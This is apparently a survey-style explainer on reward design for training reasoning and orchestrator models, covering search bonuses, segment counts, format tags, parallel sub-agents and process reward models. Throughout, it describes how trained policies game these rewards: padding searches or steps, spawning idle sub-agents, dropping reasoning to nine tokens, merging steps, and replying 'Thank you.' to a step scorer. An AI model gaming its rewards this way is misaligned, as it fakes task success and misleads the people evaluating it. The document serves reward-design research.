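*Seg-ReSearch* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find and outline an object in a video when identifying it required outside knowledge, such as who had won a recent award. The model could alternate between reasoning and searching, with up to five searches. One version of the reward gave a fixed bonus for every search in the correct format. The policy quickly learned to search excessively, and its score for outlining the right object ended at 41.1 out of 100.

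The researchers' own reward makes each additional search worth less:

**R = 1 − (1 − p)^min(k, M)**

Here k is the number of correctly formatted actions, including the answer, M is a cap of 10, and p is 0.7. A direct answer earns 0.70, one search followed by an answer earns 0.91, and two searches followed by an answer earn 0.973. This bonus has a weight of 0.5 in the total reward, so the first search adds about 0.105, the second 0.03 and the third less than 0.01. The reward for finding the object can reach 4. After a few searches, the model gains almost nothing from another one unless it improves the result.

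With the tapering bonus and a reward for starting with a search similar to an expert's, the policy settled at about 2.5 searches and scored 46.0. With the tapering bonus alone, it scored 44.8, so tapering explains most of the improvement.

The fixed bonus lowered the score by only 0.2 from the 41.3 reached without a bonus. That difference is too small to mean anything, because scores without a bonus ranged from 38.5 to 41.7 when the researchers varied the number of training examples. With the fixed bonus, the policy ran many more searches but gained no accuracy. Without a bonus, it hardly changed how often it searched, which explains why the researchers wanted some incentive.

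Tapering limits how much reward the policy can get from useless searches, but the bonus still depends only on the format of the searches. GRPO can also magnify a tiny bonus when all the answers in a group otherwise receive the same reward. This was probably less of a problem here, because part of the outcome reward measures how clearly the chosen video frame shows the object, which often differs between answers.

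### A target number of segments

A target count avoids rewarding either endless additions or endless cuts. Gui and colleagues use one in CoSMo, a method for questions that require a model to combine several facts. Each question comes with a reference number of steps, k\*. If the model's numbered list has N items, the structural part of the reward is

**S = −max(0, |N − k\*| − 1)**

A correct answer earns 1, and an answer in the wrong format gets a total of −1. For a question with two reference steps, the policy can write one, two or three items without a penalty. A correct answer with four items gets 0, the same as a wrong answer with two, and a correct answer with five gets −1.

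Gui and colleagues chose this design after grouping the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by number of segments. On questions with two reference steps, accuracy was 50.23% for answers with two segments and 42.44% for answers with three. They interpret this as evidence that redundant segments harm accuracy. But the model may have written an extra segment because it was already having trouble with the question, in which case removing the segment would not help.

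CoSMo's target stays fixed as the policy improves, so the policy has no incentive to keep merging once the count is acceptable. When every answer in a group falls within the permitted range, the structural term is the same for all of them and has no effect. CoSMo is therefore less vulnerable than Step Pruner to gaming late in training.

The reward still lets the policy choose where each item begins and ends, so the policy can merge items when it writes too many or split a single step across several when it writes too few. Gui and colleagues set no limit on the length of an item because they want to leave room for detailed reasoning. A long item could therefore contain one carefully explained step or four merged steps.

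Their results contain a possible sign of merging in one model but not in another.

| Model and training | HotpotQA accuracy | Tokens | Segments | Tokens per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to reason step by step | 81.5% | 138 | 3.6 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoSMo | 88.0% | 135 | 2.6 | 52 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompted to reason step by step | 83.7% | 127 | 3.0 | 42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CoSMo | 89.1% | 108 | 2.8 | 39 |

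On HotpotQA, whose questions mostly need two facts, the Llama model with CoSMo wrote almost as many tokens as before but divided them into fewer segments. Merging segments would produce this pattern, but so would the fuller explanations that Gui and colleagues wanted. They count the drop in segments as a reduction in redundancy, but this model's token count hardly supports that. Accuracy improved in both models, so any merging did not prevent them from learning the task.

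The main run was also an easy test of the reward. Before reinforcement learning, Gui and colleagues had a larger model merge or split the steps of example solutions to match the reference number, then trained the policy to imitate the results. The Llama model then averaged 2.1 segments on HotpotQA, so most of its answers were probably within the permitted range, leaving the structural penalty little to correct. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning reduced the average from 3.6 segments to 3.2, while the number of tokens rose from 138 to 145.

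*Think in Blocks* instead penalises both the number of blocks and their average length. Merging two blocks of 100 tokens into one of 200 lowers the first penalty but raises the second, so whether merging raises the total reward depends on the weights. With both penalties, the policy can again increase its reward by cutting useful text, as it can with a token penalty. The reward also penalises any difference between the number of blocks the policy declares and the number it writes. This keeps the declaration accurate, but the policy controls both numbers, so it can declare one block and put everything in it.

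### Rewards for tags

A format reward usually checks only whether certain tags are present. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version that adds the format reward to the outcome reward with equal weight. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer with the tags earns as much as a correct answer without them. Once every answer in a group has the tags, the format points cancel out, so they don't affect whether the policy writes anything between the tags.

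The experiment in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* shows how reasoning can disappear under such a reward. Qwen3-8B read a research goal and two ideas, and had to predict which idea would perform better on a benchmark. The reward was

**R = C + F₁ + F₂**

where C is 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, F₁ is 0.5 if the thinking tag is present and −0.5 if not, and F₂ does the same for the label "Answer:". A correct prediction in the right format therefore earns 4, whether or not any reasoning comes before it.

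Shortly before step 24,000, the model's outputs grew much longer and the reward fell sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens. Training cut outputs off at 3,600 tokens, so many of the long ones may have ended before giving an answer. Very short outputs avoided that risk, and the reward did not penalise them for giving no reasons.

The researchers call this a clear case of reward hacking, but the model's predictions had improved. The trained model, Reason-DAPO, was correct on 72.73% of pairs, compared with 25.31% for the untrained model when it reasoned before answering. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Another version of Qwen3-8B, trained to imitate correct predictions with no reasoning, scored 77.10%, so writing out reasons seems to have been unnecessary for good predictions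 on this task.

The label fits only the format reward. The researchers wanted an explanation between the tags, but the policy earned the reward with almost nothing there. It earned no more this way than it would have with a full explanation.

The researchers first tried to restore the reasoning by adding another count-based term, a penalty on outputs of fewer than 600 characters. They also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy learned to repeat three or four sentences before its prediction.

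Training the model on examples before reinforcement learning worked better. The researchers trained it to imitate explanations for 170 pairs of ideas, taken from papers that had compared the two. It then kept writing coherent reasons throughout reinforcement learning with DAPO and scored 71.35%. With Dr. GRPO instead, the same starting model got the same score, but its explanations often became superficial. For instance, it would write that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though neither description gave a date.

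## Rewards for parallel branches and sub-agents

In parallel reasoning, a model splits a problem into parts, works on several at once and then joins the results. Some systems do this inside a single chain of thought. The policy writes a short outline of each part, copies of the same model write the branches at the same time, and the policy reads them all before it continues. In other systems, a model called the *orchestrator* gives tasks to sub-agents, which can search or run code and report back. The user's wait depends on the critical path, the slowest sequence of steps that must run one after another, so branches save time only if they shorten it.

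### Why training falls back to serial work

An outcome reward is the same for a correct answer whether one agent or ten produced it. Parallel attempts also tend to start at a disadvantage. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two base models to imitate either serial or parallel solutions. On AIME 2024, the parallel version scored lower than the serial one, by 5.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

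Suppose an orchestrator makes 16 attempts at a task. It works alone in eight, succeeding in five, and delegates in the other eight, succeeding in two. Under GRPO, the average advantage is +0.38 for working alone and −0.38 for delegating, so delegation becomes rarer. Once no group contains a delegated attempt, training can't reveal that better delegation would have helped. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, calls this *serial collapse*.

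### Kimi K2.5's reward

Kimi K2.5 builds on a model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Its developers trained it as an orchestrator with the reward

**R = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish**

Here r_perf scores the solution, r_parallel rewards the creation of sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of sub-agents that complete their tasks. The developers lowered the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only r_perf counted at the end.

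The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes r_parallel as a reward for real speed-up over serial work. The technical report instead calls it an "instantiation reward". A reward for instantiation is much easier to game, because creating an idle sub-agent earns the reward but saves no time. The report calls this *spurious parallelism*.

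The developers added r_finish to prevent this. The term favours tasks that sub-agents can finish, whether or not the tasks are useful. An impossible or unfinished task lowers the reward, but telling a sub-agent only to reply "ready" does not. Training updates only the orchestrator, so the sub-agents can't learn to claim completion too early, but the orchestrator can still learn to give them trivial tasks.

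Lowering the weights to zero removes the reward for idle sub-agents, but r_perf does not penalise them if they don't affect the result. According to the survey, Moonshot AI has published too little about the optimiser, data and ablations for others to reproduce the method. If the optimiser divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, then in groups with equal performance a shrinking λ₁ keeps nearly its full effect until λ₁ is close to zero.

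### Critical steps

The developers also limited how long each attempt could take, using a measure called *critical steps*. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents. The measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent in each stage:

**Critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)**

Suppose an orchestrator has to list the opening years of 12 museums. Looking up each museum takes three steps, creating sub-agents takes one, and writing the list takes one more.

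| Plan | Sub-agents | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does everything | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Four sub-agents look up three museums each | 4 | 38 | 11 |
| One looks up all 12 and three reply "ready" | 4 | 41 | 38 |
| Four each look up all 12 | 4 | 146 | 38 |
| Four look up three each and eight reply "ready" | 12 | 46 | 11 |

Every sub-agent in the table finishes its task, so a reward for creating and finishing sub-agents can't distinguish the fair split in the second row from the padded plans in the third and fourth. If the reward is given for each sub-agent, the last plan gets the highest reward.

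With a limit of 20 critical steps, the fair split would succeed, and the plans that need 37 or 38 would run out of steps. Real decomposition would then raise r_perf without any bonus for parallelism. However, the last plan would also succeed, because among the sub-agents, only the slowest counts toward the limit. The limit removes the benefit of padding that replaces real decomposition, but it doesn't penalize padding added to a real decomposition.

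Kimi K2.5's training also included tasks that are hard to complete serially within the step limits, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. These tasks may have done as much as r_parallel to teach the model to delegate, but the two were used together, so the training results can't separate their effects.

During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On broad search tasks, the trained system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and incorrect items, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Some of this gain may come from doing more total work, because the test on the WideSearch benchmark allowed the orchestrator and its sub-agents up to 100 steps each.

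In *SwarmBench*, the finished model ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speed-up was no greater than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer. The model may have kept delegating too much after the bonus ended, though the benchmark can't establish where that habit came from.

Repeated work also inflates the benchmark's measure of speed-up, which divides the time a run would have taken serially by the time it actually took. Measured in steps, the fair split in the museum example scores 38 / 11, or about 3.5, while four sub-agents that each do the whole job score 146 / 38, or about 3.8.

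### ThreadWeaver's capped bonus

Lian and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, first to imitate parallel solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The reward was

**R = C + C · min(0.5 · η, 0.2), where η = 1 − L_longest / L_total**

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L_longest is the number of tokens on the critical path, and L_total is the number across all branches. Only a correct answer can earn a bonus, which is at most 0.2.

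The trained model averaged 71.9% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 72.2% for a serial model trained on the same questions. Its critical path averaged 13,200 tokens, compared with 15,100 for the serial model. Running time also fell. On 50 problems, spreading the branches over four processors cut the average from 162 seconds to 142.

Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the policy created redundant branches to collect the bonus. They credit the imitation stage, a limit of 40,000 tokens across all branches, and the small, capped bonus. The cap probably did little by itself, because an answer reaches it only when η is 0.4, and the model's average token counts on AIME 2024 give an η of 0.20 and a bonus of 0.10. The averages on the other five test sets give no higher values of η.

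Their main method subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They also trained a version that does divide, and compared the two on AIME 2024. The last row of the table is calculated from the average token counts.

| Result | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 79.9% |
| Total tokens | 30,100 | 21,100 |
| Critical path | 18,700 | 16,900 |
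| Approximate bonus per correct answer | 0.19 | 0.10 |

With division, the model earned nearly twice the bonus, but it was less accurate and its critical path was longer. It wrote so much extra text in parallel that η rose even though the user would wait longer. Lian and colleagues present this as unstable training, but it also fits the definition of reward hacking. By these averages, the worse model would earn slightly more total reward per question, about 0.89 compared with 0.88.

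They explain that in groups of correct answers, the division cancels the small weight on the bonus, which matches the earlier calculation. The imitation stage, the token limit and the cap did not prevent the problem. The evidence is one comparison on 30 problems, with 32 answers to each, but it isolates a cause.

Even the better model sometimes repeated work across branches. In one example, it had to find how many zeros 42 factorial ends in. One branch was supposed to calculate the answer and the other to check the method on smaller numbers, but Lian and colleagues report that both branches did both jobs. They attribute this to weak instruction following. Repetition can also raise the bonus. If a policy puts half of a 4,000-token serial answer in one branch and repeats that half in a second, the critical path is still 4,000 tokens but the total rises to 6,000. The bonus then rises from 0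 to 0.17, even though the answer is no faster.

Comparing the critical path with a serial model's output measures speed better than comparing it with the parallel model's own total output. On AIME 2025, ThreadWeaver's total output was 1.18 times as long as its critical path, but the serial model's output was only 1.03 times as long. On Minerva Math, another test set, the corresponding figures were 1.14 and 1.53. The second figure was higher there because the parallel model wrote less text overall than the serial model.

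*The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) introduces AsyncThink, in which an organiser assigns parts of a question to workers and merges their findings. Reinforcement learning improves how the organiser divides the work. Compared with a method that runs several complete attempts and combines their answers, AsyncThink was more accurate on mathematics and had 28% lower latency. The 28% does not measure how much time AsyncThink saves over a single serial attempt.

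### Parason's two incentives

*Parason* distinguishes *subtasks*, which are all necessary for the answer, from *trials*, which are competing attempts made when the model doesn't know which approach will work. A trial can be useful even if it fails, so it is harder to recognise as padding than an idle sub-agent. The reward is −1 for a wrong answer. For a correct one, it is

**R = 1 + 2 (−α · z_T + β_subtask · z_S + β_trial · z_R + a)**

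where z_T, z_S and z_R say how many standard deviations the answer lies above the mean in critical-path length, share of tokens in subtasks and share of tokens in trials. The term a is a capped bonus of the same form as ThreadWeaver's. The two incentives pay for putting text in branches, and only α penalises a long critical path.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model under six incentive settings, each with α at 0 and at 0.1. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. "Ratio" is total tokens divided by critical-path tokens.

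| Training | Answers with branches | Critical path | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 14,100 | 1.27 | 78.3% |
| β_subtask = 0.05, α = 0 | 79.3% | 16,600 | 1.75 | 80.3% |
| β_subtask = 0.05, α = 0.1 | 81.3% | 13,200 | 1.60 | 78.0% |
| β_trial = 0.1, α = 0 | 98.8% | 15,700 | 1.71 | 80.4% |
| β_trial = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 95.3% | 14,500 | 1.72 | 80.3% |

With α at 0, the ratio rose in all six runs, but so did the length of the critical path. Judged only on speed, the policy got worse even as its measured parallelism increased. Accuracy also rose, so some of the extra text may have been useful search. A run with only the correctness reward would show how much of the accuracy gain came from the incentives.

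Adding the latency penalty shortened the critical path in all six settings, which counteracted much of the slowdown, but it also lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points.

The incentives produced padding, but stronger ones also improved accuracy. With a limit of 2,048 tokens on the critical path, the imitation-only model scored 16.8% on AIME 2024. After reinforcement learning with β_subtask at 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, the scores were 16.7%, 26.8% and 34.7%. The stronger incentives evidently helped the policy do more useful work within the limit.

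More frequent branching doesn't always go with better results. Lian and colleagues list three versions of Parallel-R1, a 4-billion-parameter model that also learned to branch through reinforcement learning. The version that branched in 63.0% of its answers scored 16.3% on AIME 2024, while those that branched in 27.3% and 13.6% scored 19.4% and 18.3%, respectively. The extra branching may not have caused the lower score, since the versions may differ in other ways.

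### ParaManager's threshold

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that can call up to four tools or agents in each round. Its parallelism reward is 1 if the average number of calls per round reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A second binary reward requires a minimum number of different tools, and the diversity reward is the average of the two. The total reward adds the diversity reward to scores for correctness, format and efficiency, each worth up to 1.

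Once the policy reaches the threshold, further calls add no reward. The efficiency score also falls when total text or tool costs exceed a budget, which discourages padding beyond that point. Below the budget, however, a useless call doesn't lower the score and can help the policy reach the threshold.

The policy can also collect these rewards without solving the problem. If both follow the format rules and stay within the budgets, a wrong answer that meets both thresholds earns 3, the same as a correct answer that meets neither. Yuan and colleagues train with standard GRPO, so the parallelism reward has the most influence in groups that are all correct or all wrong. They reduce the number of such groups by choosing questions that a larger model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

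### Which design differences matter

The systems differ in what they reward and in how they limit it.

| System | What earns the parallelism reward | Can a wrong answer earn it? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Creating sub-agents | Yes, until the weight reaches zero | Finish rate, critical steps, falling weights |
| ThreadWeaver | A critical path that is short relative to total text | No | Small capped bonus, total token limit |
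| Parason | Share of text in branches, plus a ratio like ThreadWeaver's | No | Optional latency penalty |
| ParaManager | Average calls per round above a threshold | Yes | Four calls per round, length and cost budgets |

Kimi K2.5 identifies spurious parallelism as a risk of its reward, while Lian and colleagues saw no clear gaming in ThreadWeaver. One plausible reason is that creating an idle sub-agent takes almost no effort, whereas ThreadWeaver's policy must write extra text that uses up its token limit. But the systems also differ in size, task and training data, so we can't identify the cause by comparing them.

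Experiments within each system are more informative. ThreadWeaver's comparison implicates division by the standard deviation, and Parason's paired runs show that a latency penalty shortens the critical path. The case for imitation training is weaker. Lian and colleagues left out the second stage of this training, in which the model learned from 17,491 of its own parallel solutions. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 77.9% without that stage and 79.9% with it, and the critical path was 17,600 tokens without it and 16,900 with it. Both versions had already learned from 959 rewritten examples, and the comparison doesn't include total tokens, so it can't show whether the shorter training led to more redundant branches. Rewarding ThreadWeaver's policy for the number of branches, with everything else unchanged, would test whether its original reward prevented the gaming that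 Kimi K2.5's developers describe.

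## Adding up scores over steps

A program that counts paragraphs or branches gives the same credit to a pleasantry as to a proof. To tell them apart, designers use a *process reward model* (PRM), a trained model that reads a question and the reasoning so far and scores each new step, usually by how likely it is to be correct. In practice, a step is often just the text between two blank lines. A policy can't raise these scores as easily as it can raise a count. But the training algorithm usually adds up the scores of all the steps in an answer, so the policy can again earn more reward by writing more steps.

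### How a sum rewards extra steps

Some PRMs learn from human judgements of individual steps, and others from automatic labels. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model continue each partial solution eight times. They labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. The label means that the problem is still solvable from that point. A step that restates an earlier one also passes this test, because it leaves the problem solvable.

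Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each of three steps in a solution. The sum is 2.7. If the policy adds five restatements that also score 0.9, the sum rises to 7.2, while the lowest score stays at 0.9. In general, n steps with an average score of s̄ have a sum of n · s̄. If a designer subtracts a constant c from every score, the sum becomes

**Σ (sᵢ − c) = n (s̄ − c)**

The constant acts as a penalty on each step. With c = 1, the same steps score −0.1 each, so the original solution totals −0.3 and the padded one −0.8. The policy now does best with a single step, which totals −0.1. The PRM ranks individual steps as before, but the sum now favours shorter solutions because each extra step usually lowers the total when scores are mostly negative, whereas it usually raises the total when they are mostly positive.

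Normalising the scores doesn't remove this effect. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of GRPO that uses step scores. This version subtracts the average score of all the steps in the group from each step's score, divides by the standard deviation, and credits each token with the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The policy therefore gains by adding any step that scores above the group's average.

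Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the PRM's step scores. Six restatements scoring 0.9 each therefore added more reward than a correct answer. The policy padded its answers with more and more short steps, until some consisted of a single word or an emoji. In one answer, the steps "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but every score above zero added to the reward, and the total reached 146.42.

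After one pass through the training data, the model's accuracy on MATH, a large set of competition problems, fell from 24.9% to 11.2%. With a reward for correct answers alone, accuracy reached 30.6% after five passes. Normalising the scores only delayed the drop. Accuracy was 29.7% after the second pass and 12.4% after the fifth.

Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested two common remedies on solutions they had padded themselves. With a fixed penalty per step, solutions padded with nonsense or with copies of an intermediate step still scored higher than the originals. The penalty stops padding only if it exceeds the score a filler step earns. Dividing the total score by length failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times, because high-scoring filler raises the average.

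### PURE and the worst step

People who use a PRM to choose among finished answers often judge each answer by its lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should do the same. Reinforcement learning normally credits step t with the sum of its own score and all later ones, shrunk by a discount factor γ. In this *sum-form*, with rᵢ as the score of step i, the credit is

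**Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗ rₙ**

Their method, PURE, uses a *min-form* instead. If w is the step with the lowest score, the credit is

**Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w**

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it. Later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores and then add them up as usual:

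**rᵢ\* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)**

The fraction gives each step a weight. The weights sum to 1, as in a softmax, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the others drop to zero, which gives exactly the min-form when γ is 1. Three steps that each score 0.9 become 0.3 each, and eight become 0.1125 each, so both solutions total 0.9.

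At the temperature that Cheng and colleagues used, 0.1, the total only approximately matches the worst step's score. If the worst step scores 0.5, adding 10 steps at 0.9 raises the total to 0.56, and adding 100 raises it to 0.76. Good steps do much less to offset a clearly wrong step, because their PRM gives such steps negative scores. If the worst step scores −0.5, even 100 good steps barely change the total.

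The two forms can push the same step in opposite directions. In one of Cheng and colleagues' training examples, the policy had to rotate a complex number around a point. It wrote three planning steps and six solving steps, with several errors. The table gives the PRM's scores and the credit under each form, with γ = 1 and before subtracting a baseline. The last column is calculated with T = 0.1.

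| Step | PRM score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

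Under the sum-form, training makes the planning more likely and every attempt to solve the problem less likely, including the correct fourth step. The min-form makes the whole path to the worst error less likely, much as an outcome reward would after a wrong answer.

### Three ways the policy gamed PURE's scores

*Thinking without solving* follows from the sum-form credit in the table. A plan's steps score well because they contain few claims that could be wrong. In another example from Cheng and colleagues, the policy had to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms. It wrote seven headed steps describing which identities to use, ending with an instruction to add the results, but never calculated anything.

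*One enormous step* came from the baseline, the amount that the algorithm subtracts to judge an answer against others in its group. Cheng and colleagues first tried subtracting the other answers' average step score, b, from every step. After the transformation, an answer's scores total roughly its minimum, m, however many steps it has. An answer with n steps therefore receives about

**m − n · b**

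Suppose every answer has a minimum of 0.8, and the others in the group have eight steps each. Then b is 0.1, an eight-step answer gets 0, and a one-step answer gets 0.7. The program recognised steps by their blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and the whole answer counted as one step. In an example about the median of a triangle, the answer contained an early error in the coordinates and ended with √545 instead of 30. The PRM could no longer score that error separately. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing it by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer.

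When the PRM supplied the only reward, the most common exploit was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." A PRM of this type scores each step from the question and the preceding text, so the score can't account for the reply ending there, and a polite sentence contains no mistake. Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't help, because the minimum for a reply with one harmless step is that step's score.

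The min-form encourages very short answers because adding a step can lower the minimum score but never raise it. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a bad score, a ten-step solution avoids bad scores only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a single step. This incentive to write fewer steps is weaker than the sum-form's incentive to write more.

The same collapse occurred with a different PRM. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems, using only the lowest score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward. The reward reached its maximum within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

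### What the min-form achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five test sets. With the sum-form, training collapsed at step 25, even when they added a reward for correct answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

With the min-form, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved model averaged 49.3%. At step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, as the policy began to give empty or irrelevant replies. When the researchers also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems, the policy avoided this collapse and averaged 53.3%. A policy rewarded only for correct answers, on all the problems, averaged 48.3%.

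These averages overstate the differences. The min-form's reported average is 49.3%, but the five scores listed beside it average only 48.3%, so its small lead over the correctness reward may be an error. Almost all of the combined method's gain to 53.3% comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60.0%. On the remaining four sets, the combined method averages 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for the PRM alone and 45.3% for correctness alone. The evidence for the combination is stronger on two other Qwen models, where it beat the next-best method by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

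The PRM's clearer benefit was speed. Both min-form methods needed about 30% as many training steps as the correctness reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. That figure doesn't include training the PRM itself, which learned from a large set of human labels.

### Repetition that the verifier passed

Adding a correctness reward doesn't always prevent collapse. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues combined the correctness reward with the PRM's reward and doubled the PRM's weight. For 360 steps, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training remained stable. At step 361, some highly repetitive answers that hit the length limit passed the final-answer checker, and accuracy collapsed four steps later.

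The checker tests only for the right result, which may have appeared before the repetition began. The min-form doesn't discourage repetition either, since repeating a good step leaves the minimum unchanged. The PRM could have given the copies low scores, but its training data contained no repetitive text.

Cheng and colleagues tried marking answers as wrong when a program found repeated strings in them. The policy learned to repeat itself with near-synonyms instead, and training still collapsed. An N-gram penalty would have the same weakness.

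### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues kept the sum but changed what goes into it. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

**rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)**

With η at 0.8, a restatement that scores 0.9 adds nothing, and the step "nothing", which scored 0.13, lowers the reward by 0.67. The policy can no longer raise its reward with either kind of filler. However, each step can now only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, so without a reward for correct answers, training would favor writing as little as possible.

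The Delta method subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. The last step gets zero and the one before it keeps its full score. For an answer with K steps,

**rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, with r_K₋₁ = s_K₋₁ and r_K = 0**

When the algorithm adds up these rewards, the scores in between cancel. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 become rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which sum to 0.9, the score of the first step. The sum from any later step except the last also equals that step's score. Adding filler therefore can't increase the credit for the steps before it, though a safe step can still earn more credit than a difficult one.

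The table compares the totals for three answers, excluding any reward for correctness. The third answer is a polite sentence that the PRM scores at 0.9.

| Rule | Three steps at 0.9 | The same with five restatements | "Thank you." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Delta scores "Thank you." at zero only because it excludes the last step, so a reply of two polite sentences would score 0.9. None of these rules can reliably tell a solution from a harmless reply without checking the final answer.

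When used with a correctness reward, Clip and Delta both prevented Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct from collapsing. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the correctness reward alone. Once the policy could no longer game the PRM, the PRM's scores added at most 0.8 percentage points. The gain was similar, 1.2 points, when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token.

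Step scores may not help in some settings. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many process rewards. Steps were split at sentences, line breaks or tags, and scores came from a language model, fixed rules or the policy's uncertainty. None of these rewards helped at any of three model sizes. Even where a plausible signal existed, it differed greatly between linear algebra and logical inference.

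### Merging steps by correctness

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a *generative* PRM could catch empty replies and endless repetition. This kind of PRM is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict, so it can consider the whole answer. In TP-GRPO, a method for training reasoning models, He and colleagues use a generative PRM to check correct solutions. They ask it where the solution points out a mistake, then which step caused the mistake, and then which steps in between were wrong. The PRM mainly has to follow the reasoning, which is easier than solving the problem.

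The method then merges consecutive steps with the same verdict into one unit, which He and colleagues call a thought, and gives each thought a single reward. The training program does this merging, whereas under a paragraph penalty the policy does.

In a correct solution, a correct thought earns +r and an incorrect one −r. Consecutive correct steps count as one thought, so eight in a row earn the same as three, which removes the reward for restating a correct step. The policy also gains nothing by making mistakes and then correcting them, because correct and incorrect thoughts alternate. Before any normalisation, their rewards cancel in pairs and the total is always +r, 0 or −r.

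The size of r is proportional to the share of the group's answers that are correct. It is largest on problems the policy always solves and small on hard problems, so the policy can try approaches that may fail. In a wrong solution, TP-GRPO penalises only the parts of the reasoning that the final answer relied on.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,800 problems with the full method improved by 5.98 percentage points on AIME 2024, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,070 problems improved by 6.67 points, or two of the test's 30 problems. These gains can't be credited to merging alone, and the protection that merging provides depends on the judge. The judge's series of prompts gives unstable results, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

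### A penalty for adding no information

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small models to answer questions about a supplied text. When the final answer was correct, each sentence of reasoning received a reward of 1 if a PRM classified it as supported by the text and −1 if not. This gave the policy an incentive to write sentences that were true but useless.

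Their *information-gain penalty* compares each sentence with all the earlier ones, using embeddings. If the closest earlier sentence has a similarity above 0.9 and the PRM approves the new sentence, the new one loses

**0.2 · L**

where L is the number of times the answer has restated that earlier sentence so far. The first restatement earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second 0.6, and the fifth and all later ones nothing. Five restatements of one sentence thus collect 2 points instead of 5.

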